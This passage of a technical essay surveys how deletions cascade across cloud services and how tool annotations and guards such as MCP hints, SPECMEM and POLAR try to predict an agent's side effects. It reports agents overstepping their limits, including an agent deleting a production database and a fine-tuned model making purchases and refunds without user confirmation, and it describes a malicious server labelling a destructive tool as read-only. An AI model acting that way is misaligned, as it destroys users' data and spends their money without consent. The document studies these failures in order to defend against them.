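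Azure deletes a whole subscription more slowly. When the owner cancels it, Azure stops the virtual machines and makes storage read-only. Microsoft keeps the data for 30 to 90 days and deletes the subscription automatically after 90. The owner can delete it sooner, after a waiting period that seems to have become shorter. Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, in a version from 2024, gave seven days in one paragraph and 15 minutes in another. Azure's newer text for customers in China gives three days, or seven for subscriptions bought through partners.

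An agent can cancel a subscription through the API, but the subscription can be permanently deleted early only in the web portal, so at least a person has to take that second step.

### AWS accounts

AWS keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days and then deletes them. To reopen the account, the customer has to contact support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing it. AWS's *Why do I get an error* gives 60 days for the payment, so a check should use the shorter limit.

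Several things follow other rules:

- AWS may delete a domain name registered through the account, or release it to its registrar, well before the 90 days are over.
- Subscriptions to other companies' software on AWS Marketplace continue until the customer cancels them.
- CloudTrail trails, which record activity in the account, can survive its permanent closure.
- Other AWS accounts lose any access they had to the closed account's resources, so the closure can break a partner company's systems.

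An agent can't close a standalone AWS account through the API, because the account's root user has to do it in the web console. An agent can use the API to close accounts that belong to an organization, but AWS limits the organization to closing 10% of its member accounts in any 30 days, with a minimum allowance of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. A faulty script could therefore close only 50 accounts in that time at a company with 500, but could close all of them at a company with ten.

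### GitHub accounts and Google Workspace users

Deleting a GitHub organization deletes its repositories, along with their issues and pull requests, but not its members' accounts. Deleting a user deletes the repositories that the user owns, but the user's comments in other people's repositories stay and appear under a placeholder account called "ghost". Deleting a private repository also deletes its private forks, which are copies of the repository under other accounts. Forks of a public repository remain after the original is deleted.

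Google Workspace is Google's package of email, documents and calendars for companies. According to Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, deleting a user also deletes any of their data that nobody has transferred. Google keeps some of it for 20 days, during which an administrator can restore the user. Until 2017 that period was five days.

A *secondary calendar* is one that a user creates in addition to their main calendar, often for a team. Google used to transfer it to another user with sufficient rights if its owner's account no longer existed. From 5 October 2026, deleting the owner's account also permanently deletes these calendars, according to Google Workspace's *An update on secondary calendar lifecycle changes and a new API* (2026).

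A secondary calendar's owner may not be the person the team expects. When Google gave each of these calendars a single owner, it chose one automatically from the existing permissions, according to Google Workspace's *Secondary calendar management with dedicated owners* (2025).

Microsoft, by contrast, is adding a way to recover deleted *security groups*, which give their members access to files and programs. *A Brief History of Soft-Deleted Entra ID Groups* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that administrators can now restore a cloud security group within 30 days of its deletion. The feature entered public preview in October 2025, with general release planned for February 2026.

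| Container | What goes | What stays or moves | Time to undo | Important exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud project | All its resources | Nothing in the project | 30 days | Stored files may go after 7 days |
| Azure resource group | All its resources | Some resources, through their own soft delete | None for the group | Locks and backup data block the deletion |
| Azure subscription | All its resources | The customer's Azure account | Up to 90 days after cancellation | The owner can delete it much sooner |
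| AWS account | Its content and resources | CloudTrail trails, Marketplace subscriptions | 90 days | Domain names may go earlier |
| GitHub organization | Its repositories | Members' accounts | None to rely on | Private forks go too |
| GitHub user | Repositories the user owns | Comments elsewhere, under "ghost" | None to rely on | The sole owner of an organization must transfer or delete it first |
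| Google Workspace user | Data that nobody has transferred | Transferred files | 20 days | Secondary calendars go permanently |

### Removing a departed employee

Suppose Mira leaves the invented shop, and on 12 October 2026 an agent removes her Google Workspace account:

```
DELETE https://admin.googleapis.com/admin/directory/v1/users/mira@shop.example
```

In Google's web console, the person deleting a user can choose which data to transfer. The API call has no such option, so the agent has to arrange any transfer beforehand. Here is what Mira's account owned or ran:

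| Item | After the deletion | Could a check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 240 files in her own Drive, 60 of them shared | Deleted unless the shop transfers them | Yes, from the list of files she owns |
| "Deliveries", a calendar the warehouse uses | Deleted permanently | Yes, from the calendar's owner field |
| A weekly meeting | Stays without an organizer and keeps its room booked | Yes, from her calendar |
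| A sales dashboard that reads a spreadsheet with her token | Stops updating | The token, but not who relies on the dashboard |
| A nightly script that emails customers about unpaid invoices | Stops, because it runs under her account | Probably only by asking Mira or reading her scripts |
| A key she downloaded for a Google Cloud service account | Keeps working | Yes, but in Google Cloud rather than Workspace |

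The service account is an identity for programs and belongs to a project, not to Mira, so removing her does not revoke its key. A check for unwanted deletions would not flag the remaining key, but it would be a problem for whoever asked the agent to end Mira's access.

The last day to restore her account is 1 November. If the shop has turned on Google's automatic cancellation, her future meetings disappear on the 21st day, 2 November. That timing is sensible, but it means the room bookings stay in place for three weeks and are then removed without a new request.

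Transferring Mira's files doesn't change who can open them, according to Google Workspace's *Options to preserve former employee data*, so her colleagues keep their access. But the transfer doesn't keep her token or script working. Suspending the account for a few weeks before deleting it is a good way to find such dependencies, because the dashboard and the reminders should stop while everything is still in place. Somebody still has to notice, and a missing reminder email is easy to overlook.

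### What an inventory can list

Cloud providers offer *asset inventories*, services that list a customer's resources across many products. Google has Cloud Asset Inventory, Azure has Resource Graph, and AWS has Resource Explorer. For the shop's Google Cloud project, this command counts the resources of each type:

```sh
gcloud asset search-all-resources --scope=projects/shop-prod \
  --format="value(assetType)" | sort | uniq -c
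```

The output would include lines like these:

```
   3 compute.googleapis.com/Instance
   1 pubsub.googleapis.com/Topic
   1 sqladmin.googleapis.com/Instance
   2 storage.googleapis.com/Bucket
```

This is enough to stop an agent from mistaking the project for an empty leftover and deleting it. But an inventory covers only the resource types its provider has added, and recent changes can take a while to appear. Azure's portal hides some resource types by default, so a customer who has deleted everything visible may still be unable to delete the subscription. AWS's tagging API, also commonly used to list resources, returns only those that have or once had a tag, in one region at a time.

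Tools for listing what a user owns are less developed. Google Workspace's *Secondary calendar management API* (June 2026) announced a filter for secondary calendars that belong to the organization. A program can use it to go through all users' calendar lists and read each calendar's owner from the `dataOwner` field. That covers the "Deliveries" calendar, but the check still needs separate requests for files, tokens and groups.

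Like a Terraform plan, an inventory doesn't show how much data a bucket holds or who uses its files. In Arine's case, it would have listed the bucket that the website depended on, but only the access logs could have shown that people were still loading pictures from it.

The recovery rules (the seven days for Cloud Storage, the surviving CloudTrail trails and the end of calendar reassignment) are in help pages and announcements, not in the inventory's data. A check can keep them in its own table, with the date someone last confirmed each entry. Even the provider's pages can be out of date. In April 2026, Google Workspace's *Cancel or transfer events or secondary calendars before deleting a user* still gave "early 2026" as the start of the calendar rule, although Google had already postponed it to October.

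## Google Web Accelerator and the Model Context Protocol: trusting declared side effects

A client doesn't have to look up a service's rules on help pages if the service follows a shared convention about which requests are harmless. The web has had such a convention since the 1990s, and in May 2005 Google Web Accelerator, which relied on it, deleted people's data.

### A browser add-on that followed delete links

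Google released a test version of Web Accelerator on 4 May 2005. It made browsing feel faster by *prefetching*, or loading the pages that the current page links to before the user clicks. Following a link sends a GET request, and under HTTP, the web's standard protocol, a GET request should only retrieve something.

37signals, a Chicago software company, used ordinary links to delete data in its web applications. Soon after Google released Web Accelerator, some customers reported that pages were disappearing from Backpack, the company's new organizer. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, attributes the deletions to prefetching, because Google's program was in effect clicking every link, including "delete this". *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reports deleted accounts in both Backpack and Basecamp, another 37signals product.

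The login didn't help, because Web Accelerator ran in the browser of somebody who was already logged in. The "Are you sure?" box didn't help either, because its JavaScript runs only when a person clicks the link. According to Marissa Mayer, then a director at Google, the program skipped links containing a question mark as a safeguard, because Google assumed that a link for an action such as deletion would have one, but a link like `/page/42/delete` doesn't. Mayer told Hicks that the assumption might be wrong and that Google would then have to redesign the prefetching.

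The evidence comes mainly from 37signals and a few users. Readers who tested the accelerator reported different results in comments on the blog post. One saw it prefetch only links the site had marked for prefetching, and another saw it load a link only after the pointer had rested on it for half a second. It may not have followed every link, but following a single delete link was enough to lose a page.

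The commenters also argued about whose fault it was. Ryan Tomayko blamed sites that let a GET request delete things. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard only said GET "SHOULD NOT" do this, and that developers had considered pages behind a login safe from automated programs. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, points out that "SHOULD NOT" in internet standards officially allows exceptions for valid reasons. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletion should have used a button, but added that many sites didn't follow the standard. He was right, and this mattered most for a prefetching program, because even a clear convention could be a poor guide to what real servers did.

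### What HTTP means by safe and idempotent

Each HTTP request has a *method*, a word such as GET or DELETE that indicates its purpose. RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, which is reproduced in Varnish's *rfc9110*, classifies methods by two properties:

| Method | Purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Retrieve something | Yes | Yes |
| POST | Process the enclosed data by the resource's own rules | No | No |
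| PUT | Replace something with the enclosed version | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove something | No | Yes |

An HTTP method is *safe* if the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server, though the server may still make one. In RFC 9110's example, clicking an advertisement sends a safe request but often charges the advertiser's account. A server also typically logs each request, and the log could fill the disk and crash the server. These requests are still safe under the standard, because the client didn't ask for the extra effects and so isn't accountable for them.

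The standard is now stricter about delete links than it was in 2005. If an address such as `page?do=delete` selects an unsafe action, the site's owner MUST disable that action for safe methods such as GET. This rule settles the argument between Tomayko and Heinemeier Hansson, but nothing on the network enforces it, and a badly built site can still delete a page in response to a GET.

A method is *idempotent* if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. A client can therefore resend an idempotent request if the connection fails before the reply arrives. But an idempotent request can still destroy a lot of data. The faulty lifecycle rule that would delete 5.7 million objects from the shop's bucket goes to S3 as a PUT, which is idempotent, and sending it twice would delete no more objects than sending it once.

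DELETE also doesn't indicate how much will be removed. The same method removes one contract from S3 and a whole Google Cloud project. RFC 9110's section on the method, *DELETE* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines it as removing the link between an address and what the address currently does. The server might or might not destroy the data behind it, so both a soft delete and a permanent one fit the definition.

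POST is even less informative, because each resource defines how it processes the request. Railway's `volumeDelete` call was a POST request, and so are many harmless searches whose parameters are too long for a URL. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, gives such searches a separate method that is explicitly safe and idempotent. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists QUERY as RFC 10008. If services adopt it, a guard could let those searches through and treat the remaining POST requests with more suspicion.

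### Four hints for each tool

The Model Context Protocol has a similar convention for agents' tools. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach *annotations* to each tool it offers. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post from March, lists four yes-or-no hints and their default values:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
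| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat its output as untrusted |

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. If a developer leaves every field blank, the client should assume that the tool changes data, may destroy it, can't be safely repeated and reaches outside systems. This is the right approach, and the opposite of what happened to UniSuper, where a blank field led to a deletion.

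For the invented shop's `delete_customer`, a developer might write:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_customer",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

`idempotentHint` matters because agents often repeat writes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites an experiment by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Adding an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the server recognize a repeat, reduced the rate from 28% to 4%, presumably in a different set of episodes.

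The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification keeps annotations optional and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could mark a tool that deletes the user's files as read-only. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the protocol's reference text for developers, tells clients never to base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

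That seems too strict for hints that add a safeguard. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive and the client acts on the hint, the user loses at most a few seconds to an extra confirmation. The danger comes from hints that remove a safeguard, above all `readOnlyHint: true`.

The specification also leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. According to the March post, most clients trust every server the user has installed. If someone installs a server to read their calendar, these clients also trust everything it declares about its other tools.

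### What true or false can't express

All five shops from the beginning could publish those same annotations for `delete_customer`, although the call deletes only a single row in one shop and also deletes the backup in another. The fourth shop, which purges a deleted customer's archive after 30 days, could argue for either value of `destructiveHint`.

Even within one shop, two calls to the same tool can differ enormously:

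| What differs | A small effect | A large effect, with the same hints |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Deleting a customer who never ordered anything | Deleting customer 42, which removes 1,206 rows once the invoices are gone |
| Recoverability | Deleting a contract from a bucket with versioning | Deleting it from a bucket without versioning |
| Arguments | Running `SELECT` through a general SQL tool | Running `TRUNCATE tiers CASCADE` through it |
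| Later effects | Tagging a contract `status=new` | Tagging it `status=closed`, which a lifecycle rule turns into a deletion |

The last row is a hard case because adding a tag is itself an additive change. The tool's developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false without knowing that someone else had written a lifecycle rule for that tag.

Tools that accept arbitrary commands are a more common problem. The protocol's specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, which runs whatever SQL it receives. Its developer has to choose one set of hints to cover every possible statement. If they mark the tool as destructive, a person has to approve every `SELECT`, but marking it as read-only would be false because it can also change data. It would be better to offer two tools, one for reading and one for everything else, and to connect the reading tool to the database under a role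 that can only read.

Hints on individual tools also don't cover the combined effect of several calls, such as one that deletes the invoices blocking customer 42's deletion and another that then deletes the customer. The March post makes the same point about data theft, where an agent may need one tool to read private email and another to send it out.

Developers disagree about what the hints mean. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software company Outreach, describes `destructiveHint` as "may modify or destroy data", so a tool that changes a phone number would qualify. StackOne, which sells connectors to other companies' software, sets the hint to true only if an action has the tag `delete`. A tool tagged `write` that overwrites every phone number in a list would get false, unless its developer overrode the rule. The protocol distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, so Outreach's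 definition looks closer to the intended meaning for tools that overwrite data, but too broad for tools that only add records.

Both companies set `openWorldHint` to true for all their tools because every call goes to an external service. That is a fair reading, but a value shared by every tool doesn't help a client tell them apart.

### Richer labels

In March 2026 the protocol had five open proposals for new annotations or related features. Most of them concern secrets, untrusted content and sensitive data rather than the extent of a deletion. The Model Context Protocol project has published a charter for a new group that will assess such proposals, and the group's agenda also includes *runtime annotations*. With these, a server could label a particular call after seeing its arguments. For customer 42, it could count the orders and return "310 orders, permanent". Such a label would be a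 small pre-execution check by the server, which has the best access to the data.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* replaces the yes-or-no hints with four types of effect. A *pure* tool only computes something from its arguments, and a *read* tool looks at data. A *write* tool makes a change that can be corrected later, while a *destructive* tool makes one that can't be undone. The distinction between the last two depends on consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients may have read it. A check can compare these types, combined with the resource patterns described earlier, with the task.

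The same paper reports a problem with leaving the interpretation to the model. Its small models learned to ask before destructive calls, but the habit depended on tool names they had seen in training and was much weaker with unfamiliar ones. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. A program that reads the label and holds back the call would avoid this problem.

Doshi and colleagues (2026), whose work the paper summarizes, take that approach by attaching capability labels to MCP tools and enforcing specifications over those labels. Other guards go further and predict effects from a fuller model of each tool.

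### How often the labels are missing or wrong

The protocol's maintainers write that many servers have no annotations at all. Even their own example server, which developers copy from, had them on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, according to olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. According to the paper on small agents, Trofimov and Novikov's (2026) census of 98,291 registered tools found that annotations are common but too coarse to show what a call does. Both can be true because annotations can be common across a registry and still missing from many servers.

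Neither of them gives an error rate. A server can publish all four hints for every tool and get half of them wrong, and a count of published hints would still show full coverage. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to install each server with a test account, record the data, call every tool with several sets of arguments, and compare the data afterwards. This is fairly simple for tools marked as read-only, because any change apart from logs counts as an error. It is much harder for tools marked `destructiveHint: false`, where a test that tags one contract `status=new` would find nothing wrong.

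Some errors will also appear after the test. The shop's developers might label `delete_customer` carefully in January, and in June a database administrator might add the trigger that empties price tables. The administrator has no reason to think of the tool's annotations, or even to know that the tool exists. Because `destructiveHint` is already set to true, the label would stay correct even though a call would now delete 4,000 more rows. If the new trigger ran on an update instead, an update tool correctly labeled as non-destructive in January would now have the wrong label.

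### A declaration that Kubernetes acts on

Kubernetes makes a declaration matter more by attaching a consequence to it. Each admission webhook (one of the hooks described at the beginning) declares its side effects in a `sideEffects` field, and the API server uses this field to decide whether a dry run may go ahead:

| Declared value | What the developer claims | Dry run of a matching request |
|---|---|---|
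| `None` | The webhook has no side effects | Allowed |
| `NoneOnDryRun` | It has side effects but suppresses them in a dry run | Allowed |
| `Some` | It may have side effects even in a dry run | Rejected |
| `Unknown` | Nobody has determined this | Rejected |

Suppose the shop's webhook writes an entry in a billing system whenever somebody creates a pod. If the webhook is marked `Unknown`, the server would reject a dry run of the creation, because it might produce a real bill. The current format allows only the first two values, so a developer who uses it has to make the webhook safe for dry runs, or at least claim that it is.

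The server doesn't verify the claim. If the shop's developer writes `None` and leaves the billing code as it is, each dry run creates a bill. Developers also have a reason to understate side effects, because honestly declaring `Some` in the older format annoys everyone who wants to do a dry run. Still, this is better than a hint that each client may ignore, because the server treats every client the same and refuses by default when side effects are "unknown".

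### SPECMEM: a gate that relies on declarations

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao et al., 2026) tests what happens when a program acts on declared side effects. Its system makes agents faster by guessing the next tool call. While the model is still writing the call, the system finds a similar one in the user's history and uses it as a draft. It can also execute the draft early, so the result is ready when the model finishes. If a user looked up Google's share price yesterday and wants Apple's today, executing yesterday's call wastes one lookup, but if the user paid one supplier yesterday and wants to pay another today, executing yesterday's call sends money to the wrong supplier.

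Each tool therefore has a declared flag, `safe_to_speculate`. The system executes drafted calls early only for tools whose flag is set, and otherwise waits until the model has confirmed the call. Song and colleagues explain why idempotence would be the wrong test. Deleting a file is idempotent, since doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, but the drafted call may delete the wrong file. A call that isn't idempotent can be harmless inside a transaction that the system can still roll back.

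They simulated streams of 400 calls with 14 unsafe tools and 7 safe ones. About 45% of the calls went to unsafe tools, and each draft was the user's previous call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object. They compared three policies, averaged over five streams:

| Policy | Wrong irreversible executions | Early executions without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
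| Execute every accepted draft | 124 | 255 |
| Execute an unsafe draft only if it closely matches the request | 40 | 244 |
| Execute only drafts for tools declared safe | 0 | 214 |

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the zero holds by construction, since a system that never executes an unsafe tool early can't make a wrong early execution with one. The simulation measures how many correct calls had to wait for confirmation as a result, which was about 41 per stream.

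The middle row represents a system that skips the labels when it is confident enough in its guess. In replays of a public benchmark, wrong drafts scored as high as 0.9995 for similarity to the request, where 1 is identical, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of them. Scores can be this high because yesterday's payment, for example, can look almost exactly like today's except for the supplier's name.

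The zero also depends on correct labels, and in the simulation the labels were correct by definition. If the 124 errors were spread evenly over the 14 unsafe tools, mislabeling one of those tools as safe would allow about nine wrong irreversible executions per stream. Like MCP's hints, a single flag per tool also can't reflect how a call's arguments affect its safety. Song and colleagues mention a payment that is safe only if the caller supplies an idempotency key, and they suggest deciding for each call instead of each tool.

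Their gate also solves a narrower problem than a pre-execution check does, because it holds a call only until the model confirms it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have confirmed the volume deletion, so the gate would have let the call through.

### When a declaration is worth relying on

Declaring a tool's side effects takes the developer only a few words, and a client can read the declaration before the call without access to the server's code or data. Declarations can also cover effects that a rehearsal misses. For example, GitLab's developers know about the worker that later deletes a project's pipelines and can label the tool accordingly.

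The main weakness is that a declaration depends on its author's knowledge, and authors often don't know what a call will set off downstream. Google's operators didn't know what leaving a field blank in their own system would do. A developer writing a connector to someone else's service has even less information.

Enforcement can remove much of this weakness. The March post distinguishes a *hint*, which informs a decision, from a *contract*, which something enforces, and recommends putting contracts in the authorization layer or the runtime. `readOnlyHint` is the easiest hint to turn into a contract. If the tool's credential has no permission to write, the hint no longer depends on anybody's honesty. (In PostgreSQL, a read-only role may still be able to write by calling a function that runs with its owner's rights.) Developers can also test the claim before each release by calling every read-only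 tool on a copy of the data and checking that nothing has changed. A commercial contract is weaker because it may get the customer compensation but won't restore the deleted orders.

Without such enforcement, a client should let hints add safeguards but not remove them. `destructiveHint: true` is a good reason to count the affected rows and look for backups before the call, but `destructiveHint: false` is not enough reason to skip those checks, because few permission systems can guarantee that a tool only adds things. For example, PostgreSQL can let a role insert rows but not update or delete them, yet an insert can still fire a trigger that deletes rows.

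## POLAR and other guards: predicting an agent's effects from a model of its tools

A hint such as `destructiveHint` describes only one tool, but whether a call can be undone usually depends on other tools. For example, cancelling an order matters less if the agent can place it again at the same price. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that records such relations between tools. Before each call that would change data, the guard looks for a way to undo the change, and it blocks the call if it finds none.

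### Five relations and their scores

POLAR uses an *ontology*, a handwritten set of facts about what each tool does to the data and what could reverse it. It also keeps a description of the current state, which it rebuilds every turn from the database and the agent's earlier calls. Each fact in the ontology uses one of five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `inverse_of` | Another tool exactly undoes the change | w |
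| `bounded_reversibility` | The tool can reverse its own change while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| `compensates` | Another tool undoes the change at a cost, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| `irreversibly_consumes` | The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| `external_side_effect` | The effect leaves the system, for example as an email | 0 |

The weight w, at most 1, is the author's confidence in the fact. The loss, from 0 to just under 1, measures how hard compensation is.

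The search goes through the agent's proposed calls from last to first, because they have to be undone in reverse order, and looks for an undo step for each. The sequence of undo steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the tested setup, POLAR blocks the call if it can't complete this sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

In principle, the search for undo steps starts from the state after the action. The tested version doesn't simulate that state, so it checks conditions against the data as it was before the call. It also never runs the undo steps, so it doesn't confirm that the sequence it finds would work.

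### A flight change worked through

Suppose an airline's agent wants to move a passenger to a later flight. The ontology lists a compensating call that moves the passenger back for the difference in price. With invented values of 0.95 for w and 0.10 for the loss, the score is:

```
0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855      at least 0.80, so POLAR permits the call
```

If the author had set the loss at 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the same call. If the agent also changes the passenger's baggage, which scores 0.99, the minimum stays at 0.855. But if it then emails the passenger a travel certificate, that step scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0 and POLAR reports the email as the reason.

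The score combines uncertainty about an inverse with the value lost by using it, so 0.81 could mean a perfect inverse that the author isn't sure about or a certain one that loses 19% of the value. It also doesn't account for quantity, so ten changes that each lose 15% score the same as one. The choice of threshold matters a lot too. In one set of logs, only 37% of the airline decisions with a possible inverse reached 0.80, while all of them reached 0.50.

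### Results in customer-service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, in which agents handle simulated customers' requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, company and guard. One rival guard was a language-model critic, which normally made two model calls before each change, whereas POLAR makes none when it decides. The paper also prints an older critic prompt that allows only the answers REVERSIBLE and IRREVERSIBLE, but the reported results don't use that version. Another rival guard used a registry of compensating actions.

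The average task rewards for two of the companies were:

| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, critic | Airline, registry | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no guard | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.440 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.398 | 0.478 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
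| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.423 | 0.493 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.572 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

Including telecom, POLAR raised the reward in 8 of 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, it helped the weaker models and hurt the two strongest. On the shop tasks, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are hard to undo but which customers can reasonably ask for.

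One of the paper's experiments also casts doubt on the airline gains. The airline ontology contains no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted the search to exact inverses, POLAR blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full ontology in a separate run. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore gives no evidence that the ontology works better than blocking nearly every change. Such blocking probably helps a weak agent because many of the changes it proposes are mistakes.

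Nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of accidents that POLAR prevented is unknown. POLAR gives a reason for each block. In 910 cases it found no acceptable way to recover, and in 833 the obstacle was an external side effect.

### A restored project without its backups

Now suppose a hosting company's ontology contains this fact:

```
inverse_of(restore_project, delete_project, project.status, 1.0)
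```

Deleting a project changes its status to "deleted", and restoring it changes the status back, so the score is 1.0 and POLAR permits the deletion. But the company's server also purges the project's backups, which no tool can bring back, so the score should have been 0.

POLAR cannot detect this because its model of the state contains only the properties that somebody listed, and here the backups aren't among them. Something similar can happen on Google Cloud, where a restored project can come back without its stored files. Adding a condition such as "within 30 days" wouldn't help, because it is always true at the moment of deletion.

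Once somebody discovers the purge, they can add an `irreversibly_consumes` fact for the backups, but that may not be enough. In the published algorithm, POLAR reports a tool as irreversible only if no reversible relation applies, so the old `inverse_of` fact could still let the call through. The paper's limitations section, however, implies that the new fact would block it. Removing the old fact as well would be safest.

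A person has to write these facts for every new set of tools, answering questions such as whether another tool exactly undoes this one. A language model can draft them from the documentation, but POLAR ignores drafts until a person approves them, and it ignores facts that someone has revoked or disputed. This process doesn't detect changes on the server, so a tool scored 1.0 in January would keep that score even if a purge were added in June. Kang and colleagues did not measure how much effort it takes to write the ontology or the ontology's error rate.

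Experiments could replace some of this handwork. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran all 128 functions of a popular agent benchmark in its simulators and compared the data before and after each call, including attributes that the benchmark's scoring ignores. They found that 79 functions only read data and 49 write it. Deciding which writes were destructive still took judgment, and their four annotators (two people and two language models) agreed on only 38 of the 49.

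The hosting company could do something similar by deleting a test project, restoring it and comparing everything in the account. This would expose the purge only if the test project had backups and the comparison included them.

### Training or prompting the model

The agent's model could also learn the effects of its tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* fine-tuned a small Qwen model on an office assistant with 18 tools, which raised its success rate on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%. In an online shop whose 17 tools were not in the training data, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%. But over 547 tasks, the fine-tuned model made 24 purchases, cancellations and refunds without the user's confirmation, up from 7 before. Another version, trained on pairs of good and bad actions, made only 5 such calls, but its success rate fell to 67%.

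The training tools declared all their effects, so a model can't learn from them that one particular customer's database has a trigger.

Prompting had even less effect. When Kovalenko and Redchych added effect hints to the tool descriptions, none of the eight models' behavior changed measurably. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The prompts didn't tell the models to use the hints, so a firmer prompt might work better. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system for generating agent tasks, makes the description more useful by including what the database's triggers require and what they will change. That works only if whoever writes the description can read the triggers.

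Models also make mistakes about rules that are fully documented. In the MongoDB test by Chen and colleagues, four models identified exactly the right documents for 70% to 92% of the search filters. The three models that had written the filters were wrong on 10% to 31% of the ones they wrote themselves. GPT-5.5's errors usually listed too many documents, while Claude Opus 4.8 more often missed some. Missing documents is the more dangerous error before a deletion. A sheet of ten matching rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70% to 95% but didn't help GPT-5.5.

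When allowed to run the filter, GPT-5.5 and Opus reached 100%. Gemini reached only 92%, because on 28% of the items it never ran a filter that passed a check against the original. A guard should therefore run the agent's exact filter itself and report the result unchanged.

### Running the call on a copy

Running a filter only reads data, so it is safe in production. A check can test a deletion on a copy, such as a *database branch*, which shares unchanged data with the original but keeps its own changes separate. Unlike a rolled-back transaction, this test doesn't lock production tables. On a branch of the invented shop's database, deleting customer 42 would fire the same triggers and empty the same price table, and comparing the branch with the original would show the 4,000 missing rows.

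A clone of the whole application could also run its signal functions and background workers. But copies differ from production in ways that hide effects:

| What the copy lacks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Production data | Atlassian's staging environment didn't contain the site IDs, and Microsoft's internal test had no old snapshot to trigger the faulty deletion |
| Production volume | A cascade that finishes instantly on 100 test rows may take hours on several million |
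| Connected services | The rehearsal misses their reactions, or damages real data if the copy still has production credentials |
| Elapsed time | A purge due in 30 days doesn't happen during a five-minute test |

The testers can move the clock forward for software they run themselves, but not for S3. They can replace a connected service with a simulated one, but the simulation does only what its author expected the real service to do.

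*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes ToolEmu (2023), which simulates the tools with a language model so that risky actions have no real consequences. This can reveal a careless agent before anyone deploys it, but it is poor at finding a hidden cascade, because the simulation would include the cascade only if the language model happened to predict it.

Newer simulations often use ordinary programs, whose results are repeatable. For *AGENTABSTAIN* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues had language models write 42 environments with 541 tools. Automated checks confirmed that the tools ran, but not that they behave like any real company's service. The benchmark has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight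 and only then found that they couldn't book a suitable replacement. Rehearsing the whole plan on a copy of the environment would have revealed the problem before they cancelled.

*Cordon* (2026) comes closer to this for real tools. It holds back the effects of several calls and checks them together before releasing any. Unguarded agents broke the rules in all 45 risky workflows. Guards adapted from existing defenses prevented 14 of the violations, and Cordon prevented all 45. It can presumably hold an email in a queue, but a remote server starts a cascade only after it receives the call.

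### Benchmarks for effects missing from the request

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used public bug reports to confirm 547 safety failures of coding agents, 170 of which involved data loss. They note that current benchmarks rarely measure hidden data loss. The business-software benchmark by Gupta and colleagues does measure hidden effects more generally. It gives agents tasks and also asks models to predict every database change that a series of one to five actions will cause, including the table, column, and old and new values. In one example, a single update led to 88 recorded changes across four tables.

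The scoring method and the platform, ServiceNow, are the same as in CascadeBench. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged 22%. Typical errors included leaving out side effects, such as the metrics table entries that appear whenever someone creates an incident. These models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

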